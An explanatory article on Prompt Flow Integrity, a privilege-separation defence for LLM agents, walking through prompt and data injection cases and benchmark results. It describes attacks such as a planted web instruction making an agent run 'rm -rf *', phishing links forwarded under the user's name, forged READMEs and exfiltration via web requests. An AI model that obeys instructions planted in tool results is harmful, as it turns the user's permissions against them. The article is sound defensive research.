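# Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI): separating privileges in LLM agents to stop prompt injection

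## The attacks PFI is meant to stop

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) is a security design for LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to carry out a person's request by calling software tools such as email, web search or a command shell. PFI splits the agent into one part that holds all the user's permissions and sees only trusted data, and another that reads outside data and can do very little. Before outside data reaches a sensitive action, the software asks the user. Kim, Choi and Lee of Seoul National University published the design in March 2025 in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. It aims to prevent privilege escalation, in which an outsider gains, through the agent, access or actions that only the user should have.

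### One context for everything

An LLM agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a context, which is the text the model receives as input. At first, the context holds the system prompt, where the developer describes the agent's job and lists its tools, and the user's request. The model then outputs either a tool call with its arguments or a final answer. If it outputs a tool call, ordinary code runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

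After a few rounds, the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all in the same text, and any of them can change which tool the model calls next and what goes into the call. Developers can train a model to give tool results less weight than the user's words, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

It is also hard to tell afterwards which inputs influenced an output. An engineer can trace a value from one variable to the next in a conventional program, but a language model mixes its whole input, and most commercial models hide their internals behind an interface. It is safest to assume that everything in the context influenced every output. In an ordinary agent that assumption is nearly useless, because once the agent reads an untrusted web page, every later output counts as suspect.

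### The attacker and the victim

In PFI's threat model, the victim is the user, who has given the agent their own permissions, including access to private data. The attacker is an outsider who can publish a web page, send an email or edit a public document, and who waits for one of the agent's tools to fetch it. PFI also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the system prompt or the user's request, and that the tools and the services behind them are trustworthy and correctly built. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by all three PFI authors, states both assumptions explicitly. PFI depends on trustworthy tools because it uses the labels that come with their results, such as the sender of an email or the origin of a web page, to decide which data to trust.

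A tool is privileged if it reads private data or acts in the user's name, as an email tool does. A public web search is unprivileged. A tool's privilege does not determine whether its results should be trusted. An email tool, for example, can return messages from both colleagues and strangers.

Kim and colleagues leave out theft of the model itself, denial of service, and hallucination, meaning errors the model makes on its own. These exclusions deserve scrutiny in a real deployment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists another route for outsiders, tool poisoning, where the attacker hides instructions in a tool's name or description. Such a description would be in the system prompt, which PFI treats as trusted. The survey also describes attackers who register malicious software packages under names that language models tend to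 invent. If an agent made up such a name by itself, with no untrusted text involved, PFI would have nothing to flag.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in outside data and the agent follows them. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent news on LLM security. The agent searches the web, and the results include a page that an attacker has gotten into the search index. The page contains an instruction to delete all files, which enters the context along with the real news. The model treats it as part of the task, and the agent runs the shell command `rm -rf *`, which erases whatever is in the working directory.

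This attack depends on two weaknesses. The agent reads text from strangers, and the same agent can run shell commands, even though summarising the news doesn't require them. A designer could remove the first weakness by refusing all outside text, but the agent would lose most of its usefulness. Designers can do more about the second.

### Data injection

In a data injection attack, the attacker plants false or harmful content, and the agent passes it to where it does damage while carrying out the user's own request. The attacker doesn't need to give the agent any instructions.

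Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise recent news and email the summary to Alice. One of the articles contains a phishing link. The agent follows the user's request, and Alice receives the link in a message from someone she knows. This is an unsafe data flow, in which data from an untrusted source ends up in an argument of a privileged tool, here the body of an email. In another of the paper's cases, the user asks the agent to email Bob but gives no address. The agent searches old mail, finds a message from someone posing as Bob, and sends the user's text to the impostor.

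Kim and colleagues also count the agent's final answer as a privileged destination, since an attacker who controls it can mislead the user directly. In the public attack competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped design, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed it.

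In an unsafe control flow, untrusted data determines what the agent does next. For example, a user asks the agent to find a program's installation instructions and carry them out. If the agent finds an attacker's README with a step that installs malware, it will perform that step along with the others. This can happen even when the user is careful, because a request to follow "the README" is ambiguous if a shared drive holds both an official README and a forged one. Untrusted text can also steer an agent without containing commands. An agent told to book a hotel if its reviews are good will book one for which an attacker has written many positive reviews.

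The README case resembles prompt injection because the agent acts on a stranger's text in both, but the users' requests differ. The user who wanted a news summary never asked the agent to delete anything, while the user who wanted the program installed did ask it to follow the document. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request can therefore catch the deletion, but it has little basis for flagging the installation.

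### Why hiding instructions is not enough

One defence is to separate planning from reading. A planner model chooses the tool calls but receives no untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. The news-page attack then fails because the order to delete files reaches only the second model, which cannot delete anything.

The same arrangement does not stop the phishing email. The planner requests a summary of the news and receives a placeholder for the text. It then tells the email tool to send the placeholder's contents to Alice. Nothing hostile has reached the planner and its plan fits the request, but the link still goes out. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, repeats a similar example from a paper about agents that fix their plan in advance. The agent reads today's calendar and then emails the schedule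 to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can corrupt the body of the email.

The strict split has a different problem in the README case, where the planner cannot follow the document because it is never allowed to see it. The task therefore fails even when the document is genuine. Kim and colleagues argue that f-secure LLM, an earlier split design, has both problems because it allows unsafe data flows and also rules out plans based on untrusted data, even when the user wants such a plan.

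Choi and colleagues later compared how often planted instructions and planted data succeed. They used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of agent tasks in email, banking, travel and messaging, to run 935 instruction attacks and 108 data attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. With no added defence, the instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data attacks 49.1%. Splitting the agent between two models without tracking data lowered the success rate of data attacks only to 25.0%. A monitor that checked the agent's actions against the user's request failed to flag 94 of the 108 data attacks. These attacks are a narrower class than PFI's data injection, because the planted data always poses as trusted data, for example as a second email with a forged sender. The percentages therefore don't transfer to phishing links or fake READMEs, but they do show that a model can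 resist stock instructions very well and still be highly vulnerable to planted data.

The 0.2% figure also does not mean that prompt injection is solved. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant against which fewer than 1% of fixed attacks succeeded. When an automated attacker adapted the false context around its requests, the success rate rose to 96.7%.

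They also doubt that "instructions hidden in data" is the right description of the problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the email is dangerous depends on whether the approval is real, which can't be determined from the wording. They built 8,400 emails in pairs that differed by a single clause, with one email claiming an authority that the other did not, and tested two prompt injection detectors on them. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5. This supports Kim and colleagues' earlier choice to judge data by its source, regardless of how harmless it looks.

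Source labels are also not enough to decide every case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any fixed rule strict enough to block every false approval will also block some real ones. PFI passes such cases to the user, who may know whether the department head approved.

### Two ideas from system security

The principle of least privilege holds that each component of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. Android applies it to apps, which limits the harm a compromised app can do. An ordinary LLM agent violates it, because the same component reads the web and has access to the mailbox, the files and the shell. An attacker who takes over that component gains all of this access. To apply the principle, a designer must first split the agent into components that can have different permissions.

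The second idea is the separation of code from data. In a classic code-injection attack, the attacker puts machine instructions into memory that a program uses for data, then gets the processor to run them. Modern processors have a no-execute (NX) bit that marks memory as data only, and they will not run anything stored there. Kim and colleagues compare prompts to code, since both determine what the system does. But no equivalent marking can force a model to treat text only as data, so any sentence in the context may work as an instruction. PFI instead keeps untrusted text out of the powerful model's context unless the user agrees to let it in.

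The comparison also explains why data injection remains possible. The NX bit does not stop an attack that changes only a stored value in a conventional program, such as the flag that records whether a user is an administrator. Both conventional programs and agents therefore need a separate check on where data goes.

### From the Dual LLM pattern to PFI

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed the two-model split before PFI. A Privileged LLM takes the user's request and can call tools. A Quarantined LLM processes untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison warns it might "go rogue at any moment". The Controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. To summarise the latest email, the Privileged LLM instructs the Controller to fetch it and store it as `$VAR1`, have the Quarantined LLM summarise `$VAR1`, and display the result,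 `$VAR2`. The Privileged LLM receives the variable names but not their contents. Willison allowed one exception. If the Quarantined LLM picks from a fixed set of categories, the Controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it to the Privileged LLM.

Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and gives users a worse experience. Willison also doubted that asking users to approve each action would help much, since people learn to click "OK" without reading. In April 2025, Willison added a note that CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, had exposed a potential flaw in the pattern.

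*Safety of Large Language Model-Tool Integration* (Kim and Lee, 2024), a four-page conference paper in Korean, describes a scheme called prompt privilege separation. The scheme gives each piece of text a privilege level based on its source. The user's words get high privilege, and private data that outsiders cannot modify may get it too. Wiki pages, web results and shared files get low privilege. The model's output has the same privilege as the text it was based on. A high-privilege session may use every tool but reads only high-privilege text. A low-privilege session reads low-privilege text and may use only tools that handle public data. When an email arrives from a stranger, the system gives it to the low-privilege session with a short goal, such as "summarise the mail". The goal must not contain the user's secrets.

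Kim and Lee described two ways to return an answer from the low session to the high session. In "sanitization", the low session chooses the answer from a fixed list, such as whether an email concerns a meeting, research, a promotion or an announcement. In "symbolization", the answer stays inside a placeholder. For example, the high session writes that a message came from `$L0.sender`, and the system fills in the name when it shows the sentence to the user. The paper reports no experiments and leaves test data and model training for later.

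Neither Seoul paper cites Willison, and the 2025 paper does not cite the 2024 one, so the debt to the Dual LLM pattern is a guess. The link to the earlier scheme by Kim and Lee, both of whom also worked on PFI, is clearer. PFI kept the two privilege levels, the rule that data is only as trusted as its source, the rule that anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, and the placeholders, which it calls data IDs. It dropped the fixed list as a way for untrusted data to become trusted. PFI's trusted agent can specify the type of answer it wants, but the answer still returns as a placeholder, and the agent needs the user's approval to read the text.

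The two papers differ most on what a user's request permits. In 2024, Kim and Lee gave the user's words high privilege. To keep the system usable, they accepted that this allowed even harmful data flows, as long as the user intended them. A user who asks for a news summary by email intends the data flow but not the phishing link it carries. By 2025, Kim and colleagues no longer treated the request as sufficient consent, and PFI shows the user the actual data before the email goes out.

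## Building the agent: two agents, data IDs and alerts

PFI adds ordinary software to the agent loop to control which of two agents may read each tool result. The trusted agent starts with the user's request and may use every tool. PFI starts an untrusted agent only when there is outside text to read. Kim and colleagues have published their code, but whoever deploys it still has to make the main security decisions, namely which sources to trust and which tools an attacker could control without doing much harm.

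### Labelling results by source

Each tool result carries a security attribute, which records where the data came from. The attribute is the sender's address for an email, the site for a web page, and the person who created the event for a calendar event. The tool's developer defines the attribute. If the result doesn't include the source, the tool needs a second call to find it.

If several people could have written the data, the developer records the least trusted of them. A cloud document that anyone with the link can edit therefore counts as public, even if the user wrote all of it. In the Slack tools that Kim and colleagues labelled, the source of a channel message is the channel, so a user who trusts a channel trusts everyone who can post there.

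Some tools mix data from different sources and have to be split. One AgentDojo travel tool returned a hotel's rating together with its reviews. Kim and colleagues split it into two tools, because the rating comes from the travel service and the reviews can come from anybody.

The developer marks each result as Trusted, Untrusted or Transparent. "Trusted" suits a tool's own status messages, such as confirmation that it has deleted an email. "Transparent" suits tools like a calculator, whose output depends only on the input, so the output keeps the input's sources. Users can also set trust by choosing Trust Once, Always or Never. By default, PFI trusts no outside source and treats data of unknown origin as untrusted. A result with several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted.

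The default is safe but tiresome, since almost everything the agent reads can trigger an alert. Trusting a source removes some alerts, but it also lets that source's text into the trusted agent's context verbatim, where it can influence the use of every tool. A user who trusts a news site only to stop alerts about news summaries also gives its commenters a chance to instruct the trusted agent. PFI has no intermediate label for a source that is reliable enough to quote but whose text the agent should not follow as instructions.

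Kim and colleagues went through the plugins of LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, to find out whether developers could label real tools this way. They concluded that most results could be labeled with a source. They leave the harder question of which sources to trust to developers, security experts and users.

### Two access tokens

An access token is a credential that determines which tools and resources an agent may use. The trusted agent holds the privileged token, and the untrusted agent holds the unprivileged one. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they apply even if an attacker completely controls the untrusted agent.

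For web services, PFI can rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The privileged token for a cloud drive gives access to every file, and the unprivileged one only to public files. For the command shell, the developer gives the trusted agent the normal shell and the untrusted agent one inside a sandbox, a closed environment that exposes only the directories the developer has chosen. A planted command to erase all files would then affect only those directories.

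Most tools are easy to classify by whether they access private data or act in the user's name, but paid tools are harder. Kim and colleagues class a paid search service as privileged because each search costs the user money, and one with a free quota as unprivileged. An attacker could use up the quota, but that would be denial of service, which PFI does not try to prevent. In the AgentDojo tools, the unprivileged token covers public files, web pages, travel information and the current date, but none of the email, banking or Slack tools.

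Unlike Willison's Quarantined LLM, which had no tools, PFI's untrusted agent may have some, so it can follow a link or look something up while it works through a document. But a web tool also lets a compromised agent send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

That matters because untrusted data can be private. For example, a letter from the user's new doctor is confidential but comes from an address the user has never marked as trusted. If one untrusted agent reads both that letter and an attacker's email, the attacker can use the email to instruct the agent to send the letter to the attacker's site. PFI labels data for trust but not for confidentiality, while the agent framework described in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) labels each piece of content for both. Someone building a mail assistant with PFI would do better to leave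 web access out of the unprivileged token.

### Data IDs

PFI adds a trusted result to the trusted agent's context, as an ordinary agent would. It stores the text of an untrusted result in a separate table, along with its source record, and gives the trusted agent a data ID such as `#DATA0`.

The trusted agent can write this ID into a later tool call or its final answer. PFI replaces the ID with the stored text just before the tool runs or the answer goes out, so the trusted agent's model never receives the attacker's wording.

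But the trusted agent can't read the data behind an ID. It can forward a whole web page as `#DATA0`, but it has to delegate any work that depends on the contents, such as picking out a date or deciding which of several search results is relevant.

### Typed queries

To get information from untrusted data, the trusted agent writes a query, which is a list of field names and their types. For a news article, it might be `{"title": "string", "summary": "string"}`. Other types include integers, booleans (true or false) and dates, and a query can combine types into lists or nested records. A special type, `prompt`, is for text that the trusted agent needs to read itself.

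PFI then starts a new untrusted agent, whose context holds its own system prompt, the data and the query, but not the user's request or the results of earlier tool calls. Because each untrusted agent is new, an instruction planted in one page can't stay in memory and affect how the next agent reads another page.

The untrusted agent returns a value for each field. Unless the field has the type `prompt`, PFI stores the value and gives the trusted agent a new data ID. The trusted agent can then refer to `#DATA2`, which is meant to be a date, without access to the date itself. PFI also merges the source records, so an answer based on several pieces of data keeps all their sources.

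The model may write a poor query, such as one for the wrong field. This can make the task fail, but Kim and colleagues argue that it does not weaken security, because the answer still comes back as a data ID or needs the user's approval.

PFI returns even a yes or no answer as a data ID, so the trusted agent can't use it to decide what to do next. For example, an agent asked to book a hotel if its reviews are good can't decide whether to book it unless the user lets the agent read the answer.

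The later design in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is more permissive here because it allows what the paper calls typed releases. For example, an agent may need a file name from an error log that an attacker could have written. Trusted code checks that the value is a valid path in the project and releases it for one field of a tool call, but the value still can't choose the tool or mark an action as approved. This can spare the user a question, but somebody has to write a check for each kind of value, and a check can only test what it has rules for. For instance, it can confirm that a hotel verdict is a yes or a no, but not that the reviews behind it are real.

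Queries can also leak a little information from the trusted agent to the untrusted agent, because the trusted agent may have seen private data and it chooses the field names that the untrusted agent reads. One of the paper's sample names, `dental_appointment`, tells the untrusted agent something about the user. Kim and colleagues present the query as a safeguard against such leaks, and it does keep the trusted agent's context away from the untrusted agent. The trusted agent also writes its queries from trusted data alone, so an attacker can't order it to put a password in a field name. In their 2024 scheme, Kim and Lee relied on the model itself to limit leaks through the goals passed to the low-privilege session, reasoning that a model with no malicious intent will usually not pass on user data that the task doesn't require.

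PFI's field names depend on the same restraint, because a model writes them. An attacker can't choose what leaks through the names, but can collect it after taking over an untrusted agent with web access. An agent without web access can't send the names out directly.

### Prompt transformation

For tasks such as following an installation guide, PFI can let the trusted agent read untrusted text through prompt transformation, which puts the text into the agent's context unchanged.

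Before this can happen, the trusted agent must request the text by giving a field in its query the type `prompt`, and the user must approve. An attacker can't start the process with a sentence in the guide, because the trusted agent has not read the guide when it writes the query. In the installation case, the query might have one `prompt` field for the instructions. The untrusted agent extracts them, and PFI pauses for the user's approval.

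This is the most consequential approval in the design. Once the user agrees, PFI treats the text as trusted. If the trusted agent then writes shell commands based on the guide, those commands contain no data IDs, so they don't trigger another alert. By agreeing, the user approves whatever the agent later does with the text, so they need to read all of it first.

Under the same rules, the trusted agent can handle short instructions by requesting the installation command as a `string` and passing the resulting data ID to the shell. The user then sees the exact command and approves only that. This won't work for a guide where the next step depends on the result of the last one, because the trusted agent still can't read the instructions.

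### The two alert rules

PFI has two guardrails, each with a simple rule.

- **DataGuard** alerts when a data ID appears in a tool call that the untrusted agent could not make, or in the final answer.
- **CtrlGuard** alerts when a query answer has the type `prompt`.

DataGuard detects unsafe data flows, and CtrlGuard detects unsafe control flows. Both are ordinary code that checks for an ID or a type, so neither has to judge whether a text looks malicious. An alert shows the user the untrusted data, its source and how the agent is about to use it. The user can approve or block that use.

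DataGuard's rule refers to the untrusted agent because an attacker who controls that agent can already do anything its token permits. The attacker therefore gains no new power if the trusted agent puts `#DATA0` into a public web search, but if the trusted agent puts it into an email, the attacker's words go out under the user's name. Whether a call raises an alert can also depend on what it requests from the same tool. A data ID in a cloud drive request raises an alert if the requested file is private, but not if it is public.

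The unprivileged token therefore also determines the number of alerts. If a developer gets tired of approving calendar entries and adds the calendar tool to that token, the alerts stop because the untrusted agent could now make the same call. But any web page with a planted instruction can then get the untrusted agent to create calendar entries without an alert.

The rule also ignores what else is in a call. For example, the trusted agent might get a web address from a stranger's page, as a data ID, and add the user's phone number to it to fill in a form. If the untrusted agent is allowed to open web pages, the call raises no alert under the rule as written, and whoever runs the site receives the number. A secrecy label, like the one in Microsoft's framework, would give the software something to check here.

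### A conference, from search to email

Kim and colleagues illustrate the process with a request to look up a conference and email its details. Suppose the user has supplied the recipient's address and the search finds two pages, neither from a trusted site.

| Step | What the trusted agent does | What it gets back | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Calls the web search tool with the conference's name | `#DATA0` and `#DATA1`, one for each page | None. The call contains no data ID. |
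| Extract | Sends both pages to an untrusted agent, with a query for a date and a place | `#DATA2` for the date and `#DATA3` for the place | None. Neither field has the type `prompt`. |
| Send | Calls the email tool with a message that contains `#DATA2` and `#DATA3` | A confirmation, if the user approves | **DataGuard**, before the email leaves. The untrusted agent can't send email. |
| Answer | Tells the user that it has sent the email | Nothing further | None. The answer contains no data ID. |

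If one of the pages contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, only the untrusted agent reads it, and that agent has no access to the inbox. The attacker can only corrupt the two values. The untrusted agent might return a phishing link as the "place", and the alert would show the user that link.

A wrong date is harder to catch because it looks just like a right one, so the user can judge it only by its source. The date comes from an agent that read both pages, so the date's record lists both sites and doesn't show which one supplied it.

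If the request instead required the agent to look up the address, as in the case of the false Bob, the address would also be a data ID. The alert would then cover both the message's address and its content, and the user would have to check both.

### A plain summary also triggers an alert

The conference request ends in an email, so a warning is easy to justify. But DataGuard also raises one when the user only wants a summary of today's news from sites they haven't trusted. The search returns `#DATA0`. The trusted agent queries it for a summary, receives `#DATA1`, and writes a final answer that consists of little more than that ID. This triggers the warning because DataGuard's rule covers any data ID in the final answer.

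The agent has touched no private data and performed no action on the user's behalf. PFI raises the alert only because it counts the final answer as a privileged destination. But the user has to read the summary to decide whether to accept it, and by then they have already seen any false claim in it, so the alert serves mainly as a notice of where the text came from.

Changing the unprivileged token doesn't remove this alert, because the rule for final answers doesn't depend on the token. The user can stop the alert by trusting the news sites, but then the sites' articles go straight to the trusted agent, which holds the privileged token. A developer could instead drop the rule for final answers and print the sources beside each summary. That would spare the user a click and keep the articles away from the trusted agent, but PFI would no longer let the user block a misleading answer.

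## Judging the result: security, completed tasks, alerts and cost

PFI blocks some attacks by keeping hostile text away from the trusted agent. For others, it alerts the user and relies on them to refuse. Kim and colleagues tested both defences together and report that no attack succeeded. They also report that, with PFI, the agent completed fewer tasks, often had to question the user and cost more to run.

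### The two benchmarks

Kim and colleagues took all 97 user tasks from AgentDojo and changed 10 of them to involve untrusted data. AgentDojo's 609 attack cases focus on planted instructions, so the researchers added 97 data injection cases with material such as phishing links and false information.

Their other benchmark was the operating-system part of AgentBench, a 2023 test suite in which an agent does jobs on a computer through shell commands. AgentBench OS had no attacks, so Kim and colleagues added a malicious application that can write to one shared directory and tries to read or change files elsewhere. They ran 19 tasks, 14 of which they wrote with some help from ChatGPT. They chose only tasks that read file names or file contents, because an attacker can interfere with those. A high attack rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how risky ordinary shell work is.

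Kim and colleagues compared PFI with a plain agent that reads everything in one context. They ran both on 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Few people would build a new agent on any of these models today, so the scores are best read as a record of how agents performed at the time.

The evaluation uses two measures besides the number of completed tasks. The Secure Utility Rate (SUR) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes and on which no attack succeeds. The Attacked Task Rate (ATR) is the share on which an attack succeeds, whether or not the agent completes the task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the plain agent completed 79 of the 97 tasks, but attacks succeeded on 67 of those 79, which leaves 12 tasks and an SUR of 12.37%. PFI completed 60 tasks, and no attack succeeded on any of them, so its SUR was 61.86%.

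Each cell below gives the plain agent's score in per cent, followed by PFI's.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed | SUR | ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 81.44 → 61.86 | 12.37 → 61.86 | 81.44 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 63.92 → 48.45 | 22.68 → 48.45 | 63.92 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.41 → 64.95 | 44.33 → 64.95 | 39.18 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.95 → 47.42 | 31.96 → 47.42 | 47.42 → 0 |
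| AgentDojo | **Average** | 72.68 → 55.67 | 27.84 → 55.67 | 57.99 → 0 |
| AgentBench OS | GPT-4o | 89.47 → 68.42 | 0 → 68.42 | 100 → 0 |
| AgentBench OS | GPT-4o-mini | 78.95 → 57.89 | 0 → 57.89 | 100 → 0 |
| AgentBench OS | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.68 → 68.42 | 5.26 → 68.42 | 94.74 → 0 |
| AgentBench OS | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.47 → 68.42 | 5.26 → 68.42 | 94.74 → 0 |
| AgentBench OS | **Average** | 82.89 → 65.79 | 2.63 → 65.79 | 97.37 → 0 |

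PFI lowers the completion rate by about 17 percentage points on each benchmark. On AgentDojo, that is nearly a quarter of the plain agent's completion rate. This loss isn't visible in the SUR column, because SUR rises whenever blocked attacks outnumber lost tasks. AgentBench OS has only 19 tasks, so each one accounts for 5.26 points, and Claude's whole drop there is one task.

Kim and colleagues report an average SUR of 67.79% for PFI on AgentBench OS, but their per-model results average 65.79%. The higher number is probably a typo, since they report a 63-point improvement in their conclusion, which fits the lower one.

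ATR also rises with the number of attacks tried on each task, even when the agent stays the same. Against the plain GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, 39.41% of prompt injection attempts succeeded, but 73.20% of tasks had at least one success.

### The comparison with two earlier designs

Kim and colleagues also scored IsolateGPT, which gives each application its own agent, and f-secure LLM. With GPT-4o, IsolateGPT had an SUR of around 10% on both benchmarks. f-secure LLM reached 40.21% on AgentDojo and 10.53% on AgentBench OS.

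They wrote both versions themselves for the test, so the scores may not carry over to the original software. AgentBench OS is also a poor fit for IsolateGPT, which works by separating applications. The benchmark's only tool is the shell, so there is almost nothing to separate.

The PFI paper's version of f-secure LLM is PFI with some features turned off, mainly the alerts and the option to let the trusted agent read untrusted text. The comparison is therefore a poor test of f-secure LLM itself, but it shows how much of PFI's score comes from the features that involve the user. Those features account for 21 of PFI's 60 secure tasks on AgentDojo and 11 of 13 on AgentBench OS.

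### Why tasks fail

Kim and colleagues examined 108 failed tasks and traced 59 of them (54.63%) to invalid use of data IDs. The models had trouble working with data they could not read, even though the trusted agent's system prompt explains these placeholders with examples and tells the model not to make up information in their place.

Kim and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model (training it further) on PFI's way of working so that it completes more tasks. The software around the model would still enforce security as before. A poorly trained model would mainly complete fewer tasks, but it might also ask to read untrusted text more often than necessary, which would require more approvals.

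Newer models may handle data IDs better without special training, but the 2024 results offer little evidence that they will. GPT-4o lost 19.58 points on AgentDojo, more than the 15.47 lost by the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

### Alerts, time and money

PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo and 1.05 on AgentBench OS. A version that alerted the user to every call averaged 4.11 and 1.84. At PFI's AgentDojo rate, a user who gives the agent 20 tasks a day has to answer about 30 alerts. IsolateGPT raised fewer alerts than PFI, but attacks got past it on more than 70% of tasks.

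| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentBench OS |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.45 → 8.91 seconds (+63%) | 3.15 → 9.91 seconds (+215%) |
| Tokens (the units of text that models process) | 5,731 → 10,923 (+91%) | 3,308 → 11,709 (+254%) |
| Cost | 1.6 → 3.0 cents (+88%) | 0.8 → 2.9 cents (+277%) |

Most of the increase comes from the untrusted agent's extra model calls. On AgentDojo, the increase is three and a half seconds, which is too short for almost anyone to read and answer an average of 1.49 alerts, so a real user would wait longer than the time in the table.

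AgentBench OS costs more because the trusted agent kept trying when the untrusted agent couldn't answer a query. It assumed that a file was missing or a permission was wrong and tried other shell commands. On AgentDojo, it gave up and reported the failure. Kim and colleagues propose letting the untrusted agent return one of a fixed set of error messages, which would probably save money. The fixed set would limit the damage a compromised untrusted agent could do, but that agent could still pick the message that sends the trusted agent in the direction the attacker prefers.

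### The zero assumes a user who refuses

Kim and colleagues count an attack as failed as soon as PFI raises an alert, because the user can refuse. They don't report how they answered alerts when they measured completed tasks. A task that involves emailing a web summary can't finish if the user refuses, so the completed tasks presumably include approvals. If so, the SUR is the rate for a user who approves every legitimate action and refuses every malicious one.

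The scoring also puts the plain agent at a disadvantage. A data injection attack counts as successful if the attacker's data reaches a privileged tool or the final answer. The plain agent never raises an alert, so it fails even when any reader would recognise the planted text as nonsense. An alert is enough for PFI to pass, even if its user would have approved the text.

The result of zero successful attacks is much more reliable for prompt injection than for data injection. The split between the two agents stops planted instructions even when the user is careless, unless the user has let the trusted agent read them. But a phishing link in a requested email, which is a form of data injection, gets through unless the user stops it.

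The rebuilt f-secure LLM roughly shows how PFI would perform for a user who approves every alert. Its SUR on AgentDojo was 40.21%, well above the plain agent's 12.37%. On AgentBench OS it was 10.53%, so most of PFI's advantage there depends on how the user responds to alerts. The comparison is inexact because a user who approves everything would also let untrusted text into the trusted agent. The agent might then complete more tasks, but it would be exposed to more attacks.

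A PFI alert always means that data from an untrusted source is about to reach a privileged place, but it doesn't mean that the data is harmful. Kim and colleagues write that fixed rules let PFI avoid false positives and false negatives, which is true only in this sense. If one in a thousand alerts involves an attack, the user sees 999 harmless ones and may learn to approve them all by habit. Willison raised this worry about the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, and PFI does little to address it beyond showing the data and its source.

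Kim and colleagues concede that users may lack the expertise to decide, or may approve blindly for convenience, and leave a better permission system to future work. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that asking the user to endorse an action creates approval fatigue and gives the attacker a person to deceive. They consider the deepest open problem in the field to be tasks where untrusted content has to drive an action.

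### The trust lists came from the benchmark

PFI trusts no outside source by default, but Kim and colleagues trusted some in their tests. They trusted the user's address, everyone at the user's company, private files, three named Slack members, the BBC and *The New York Times*, and every site ending in `.gov` or `.edu`. They also made up a list of sources that a user might have approved, including a travel company's promotions address and Netflix notifications. They picked these entries from AgentDojo's data so that the tasks would contain a balance of trusted and untrusted data.

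This is a reasonable way to test both halves of PFI, but the number of alerts depends on the list. A new user with an empty list would see more than 1.49 alerts per task. A more generous list would produce fewer alerts, but the user would then be trusting every student with a page on a university website.

Narisetty and colleagues object more generally that every labelling scheme depends on whoever assigns the first label, a job they found under-specified in all the systems they surveyed. The zero in Kim and colleagues' results does not cover mislabelled sources. If an attacker takes over a coworker's mailbox, PFI passes the attacker's text directly to the trusted agent.

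### Counting what the agent can do alone

An average of 1.49 alerts could mean that nearly every task needs one or two approvals, or that many tasks need none and a few need ten. An agent left running overnight could finish many of its tasks only in the second case.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that would help. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals required across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none. Both measures use runs without attacks and assume that the user approves.

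They object that developers in earlier work tended to compare a secure agent that could not ask for approval with an undefended agent that could act without restriction. This comparison makes the secure agent look worse than it is. PFI's completion rate presumably makes it look better than it is, since PFI seems to allow as many approvals as the task needs. Kim and colleagues don't report how many tasks PFI completes without approvals.

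Kolluri and colleagues also offer a fairer comparison for alerts, because many deployed agents, including GitHub Copilot, already ask for approval before consequential actions. A system that tracks where data came from can skip some of these requests. In their AgentDojo tests, even basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes into account which actions will need approval when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

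PFI's trusted agent gets instructions on how to use data IDs but not on which calls trigger an alert, so it has no basis for choosing plans that ask the user less often. Adding the alert rules to its prompt would be an easy experiment, and the alerts would still work if the model ignored the rules.

### Newer models and old attacks

The plain agents in the 2025 tests were easier to attack than some current ones. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two 2026 models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, without any added defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against either model on the banking tasks.

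The test had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition, and a model could resist an attack yet still fail the user's task. Fable 5 completed every task without an attack but none under attack, while Gemini 3 Flash still completed 60% under attack. The benchmark may explain some of the failures. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the planted text replaces the contents of the bill the user wants to pay, so no agent could complete the task. But Gemini's results suggest that this flaw can't account for all of Fable 5's failures.

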